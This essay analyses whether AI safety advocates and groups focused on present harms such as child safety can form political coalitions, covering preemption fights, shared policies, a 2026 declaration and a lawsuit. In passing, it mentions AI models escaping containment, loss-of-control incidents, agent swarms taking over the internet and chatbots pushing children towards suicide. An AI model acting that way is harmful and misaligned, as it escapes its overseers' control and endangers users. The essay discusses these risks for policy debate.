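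Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how, if the US Congress passed a bill on chatbots and children, politicians could tell voters that they had dealt with AI, while action on cyberattacks, job losses and existential risk remained stuck in partisan gridlock. This reverses the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms, but it has the same weakness. Congress was not close to passing a law on existential risk, so a chatbot bill may not displace anything.

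There is also a moral objection to using children's cases to advance another cause. The founder writes of data centre protests, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A mother whose son has died might not want to be that kind of ally. Campaigners who told her son's story to win a limit on training future models would be using it for a measure that could not have helped him.

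Having two motives is not wrong in itself, and many parents would probably welcome allies with money and lawyers. But the allies would be wrong to conceal their other aim, or to drop the children's measure once someone offers them what they want more. Parents could ask these allies whether they would still support the measure if it did nothing about superintelligence.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

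In October 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed whether AI safety should be a broad movement or a narrow one. They think the company heads' warnings of extinction are sincere rather than a marketing trick, but wrong and bad for AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by agreeing with the AI safety community that societies spend far too little on preventing disasters. In 2019, experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. They estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, and governments never acted on most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor credit effective altruists with championing this cause, and blame the underspending on voters, who reward politicians for disaster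 relief but not for preparation.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's of London does not insure against severe cyberattacks backed by states. Five years ago, Narayanan told undergraduates that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore don't dismiss Dario Amodei's suggestion that swarms of agents might take over the internet, though they find it somewhat exaggerated. They also worry about slow damage, such as the decline of journalism, which chatbots speed up by sending few readers to news sites.

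None of these dangers requires superintelligence. They think AI makes existing weaknesses worse, so people should repair the weaknesses rather than treat each one as a problem of aligning AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already set out this policy, with resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. It argued that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to behave like earlier technologies.

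They therefore complain that alarm over Coxon's prediction drew attention to the possibility they consider least well supported, when the summer's hacking had already given people a sounder reason to act. If they are right, a broad movement could ask for stronger hospitals, power grids and software, and people could join it whether they think superintelligence is a fantasy or expect it next year.

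That same month, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replied to people who call the warnings a corporate scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that accusation, but the article also cites a survey relevant to their claim that the warnings are wrong. In that survey, the latest from AI Impacts, more than half of 1,580 respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. These results show only that many researchers disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

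*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an earlier reply to their general position, suggests that the position is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, the position could still be correct. The more serious difficulty is that resilience works best against dangers people can survive and learn from. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack, but backups would not stop a system that can outwit the people defending against it. Anyone who expects such a system would think that a movement that leaves it out does not address their concern.

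The two sides could still work together on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want. They would disagree about limits on AI development, which the AI safety community increasingly demands and which Narayanan and Kapoor think could backfire.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Researchers proposed ways around this disagreement long before the pause letter. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued that the important division was between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society, rather than between people concerned with present AI and people concerned with future AI. He wanted those who sought to benefit society to unite. This would require people to change which group they identify with, but by 2023 the communities focused on present and future AI had moved further apart.

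In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that advocates cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement," the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for people settling on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. One person may want outside audits of AI to prevent discrimination and another to reduce the risk of extinction, and they can still write the same bill. They need a specific policy that serves both aims, and they have to avoid reopening the argument about reasons while the bill is in committee.

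In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk, so that people could discuss how likely a danger is without also discussing who profits from talk of it. This may be hardest for critics who consider the warnings a tool of the companies, since they think politics explains how the risks are evaluated.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *We are fighting a shared battle* proposes the few corporations driving the most dangerous AI development as a common opponent. It notes that governments and civil society have curbed corporate power before, as in the American trust-busting of the Progressive Era. Many people in AI ethics already hold this view, but it is awkward for people in AI safety who work at those corporations or hope to influence them from within.

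The two communities rarely work together in research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. Researchers in any speciality mostly write with their own colleagues, so this does not prove hostility. But it means few people have worked closely with both sides, and a coalition would need such people to negotiate its demands.

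### Which policies serve both aims

The proposal by Stix and Maas is the easiest to put into practice, provided suitable policies exist. Several do.

| Policy | Harms to users | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Lets families claim damages and gives companies a reason to prevent more | Helps only up to the amount a company can pay |
| Incident reporting | Shows whether similar cases are happening to many users | Shows when models escape or nearly cause a disaster |
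| Independent audits | Test how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis | Test containment and dangerous abilities |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff reveal that a company ignored harm to users | Lets staff reveal that a company ignored a dangerous model |
| Age limits | Protect children | Do almost nothing |
| Limits on training | Leave existing products on sale | Delay or prevent more capable models |

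Whistleblower protection is the easiest goal for advocates to share, because employees who disclose either kind of harm face the same risk of being fired or sued. Incident reporting is nearly as easy to share, because a regulator could keep one register for both kinds of incident. Companies would then find it harder to treat each case as isolated.

Audits take more negotiation. A psychiatrist can judge whether a chatbot handled a suicidal teenager badly, but not whether an agent could break out of a test environment. A law that requires an audit without specifying the expertise required could leave one side with an auditor who doesn't understand its problem.

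Much also depends on how a law defines its terms. Legislators could limit incident reports to escapes by frontier models, which would leave out suicides, or to harms suffered by children, which would leave out the attack on Hugging Face. They could also protect only employees who report catastrophic risks. People who agreed on "incident reporting" or "whistleblower protection" might then find that the law helped only some of them.

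Liability is more useful to families than to people who fear extinction, but it could still make companies more careful about smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Neither group has much reason to oppose it.

A joint campaign can include both age limits and limits on AI training only through a bargain, in which each side supports a measure that does little for its own cause. Such bargains are common in politics, but they depend on trust, because whichever side gets its measure first may lose interest in the other's.

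### The fight over state laws

The most successful joint campaign opposed a clause in a budget bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The AI industry wanted federal preemption to avoid having to follow many different sets of rules.

State attorneys general, Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups all opposed the clause. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then decided it was too weak and moved to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to delete it.

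The opponents didn't have to agree on what a good state law would contain. Parents wanted to keep laws protecting children, musicians those against copying their voices, and the AI safety community the chance of regulating frontier models. Blackburn's reasons concerned children and artists, so the AI safety groups probably owed the victory more to their partners' arguments than to their own.

Supporters of preemption tried again, but in December 2025 they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a White House plan of March 2026 that combined preemption with some gestures towards child safety and worries about electricity bills.

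Later in 2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, it would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal ones, make them easier to enforce and strengthen the federal centre that tests models. In return, the industry would get preemption of many state laws. Hashim writes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that the draft was opposed by House Democrats, who did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and that Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

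These offers test the coalition more than the 2025 clause did, because that clause threatened every member. The White House plan offered something to parents, and the Great American AI Act offered something to people who fear catastrophe. If either group accepts its offer, the others could lose the state laws they rely on. For example, federal rules on frontier models would not protect a worker from biased hiring software.

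### A declaration and a lawsuit

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 brings together a broader alliance with a positive aim, to keep humans in charge of AI. The 42 organisations behind it include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence, and Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, which work on children's safety. They also include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, which agree on very little else, and Trippenbach's employer, the Seismic Foundation.

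The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's institute are not on the list. The declaration therefore brings people who fear extinction together with unions, churches and parents, but not with some of the best-known organisations that accused them in 2023 of causing a distraction. Finding new partners is easier than reconciling with critics, and the new partners may be more useful on a bill about chatbots and children.

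The alliance seems to have helped people find one another. Three of its members, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund in the 12 November 2026 lawsuit against five AI companies. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models until safeguards are in place.

Their complaint is based on catastrophic risk and, according to Common Dreams, cites the year's loss-of-control incidents and the executives' own warnings. Brooke Istook, who runs the Heat Initiative, linked this risk to the harm done to children, saying that chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and that the same companies were now "racing to build AI systems they admit they may not be able to control".

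She reasonably uses the companies' past conduct as evidence of how they will behave with something more dangerous, which does not make the children a pretext. The argument also comes from a child-safety group speaking for itself, so the objection about using children as a means is weaker here than it would be against a group that had never worked on their behalf.

A freeze on new models would address catastrophic risks more directly than harms to users. Current chatbots would keep running, including any that still give dangerous advice. The freeze would help children mainly by keeping worse products off the market.

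The groups also face a legal problem. Matthew Platkin, the former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the suit for them, argues that the companies are causing a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. California generally lets private parties sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury of their own, which is hard to show for groups complaining of a danger to everyone. Parents whose child has died can point to an injury, but it doesn't obviously justify halting future models.

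### How much a coalition has to agree on

In Britain, too, the think tank IPPR sees a growing coalition of people worried about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *UK government risks public backlash unless it can show who benefits*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* welcomes this kind of growth. For years AI safety specialists relied on long blog posts and private meetings with people in power. The article argues that to gain wider support, they may have to give up some control over how others describe the problem.

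A public movement also brings risks that its organisers can't control. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a purported threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The incident still linked their cause to it.

Broad alliances can also conceal disagreements that matter later. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* observes that the left-wing and right-wing populists who want to rein in AI agree on little else. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argued that the AI safety community had been wrong to avoid the left, but also thought that most of the left considers AI a scam. Someone who thinks the technology doesn't work and someone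 who thinks it will soon be uncontrollable can both oppose a data centre, but they would struggle to agree on the terms of a treaty.

The larger partners are also likely to set the priorities. Catastrophic risk is a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, because environmental and labour groups have more members and stronger lobbies. Its example is a bill for an American moratorium that did not discuss how to reach an international treaty. A moratorium in one country might satisfy people who oppose data centres near their homes, but it would do little to reassure people who fear superintelligence, since they would be just as worried if another country built it.

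Leicht adds in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the best policies on catastrophic risk keep changing as the technology does. For instance, a limit on training becomes less useful if companies get more of a model's ability from computing power used after training. Specialists can revise their advice in a week, but a movement that has spent a year campaigning for a training limit can't easily switch its members to a different demand. This is a good reason not to build a mass movement around technical rules. Demands such as whistleblower protection are more durable because they don't depend on how companies build their models.

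Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* suggests that separate groups make separate arguments. One could talk to conservatives about security, and another could work with unions on jobs. Each could be open about its aims, and none would need a slogan that covers extinction, wages and teenage suicide. This would take money, which Leicht thinks may soon come from employees of frontier companies who become rich from share sales, though he worries that only a few advocacy organisations are in a position to receive it.

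Groups that campaign separately would also be easier to divide. The White House could offer one group a child-safety law, and the industry could offer another group rules on frontier models, each in exchange for preemption. To prevent this, the groups would have to agree in advance which deals to refuse, even if they never campaigned together.
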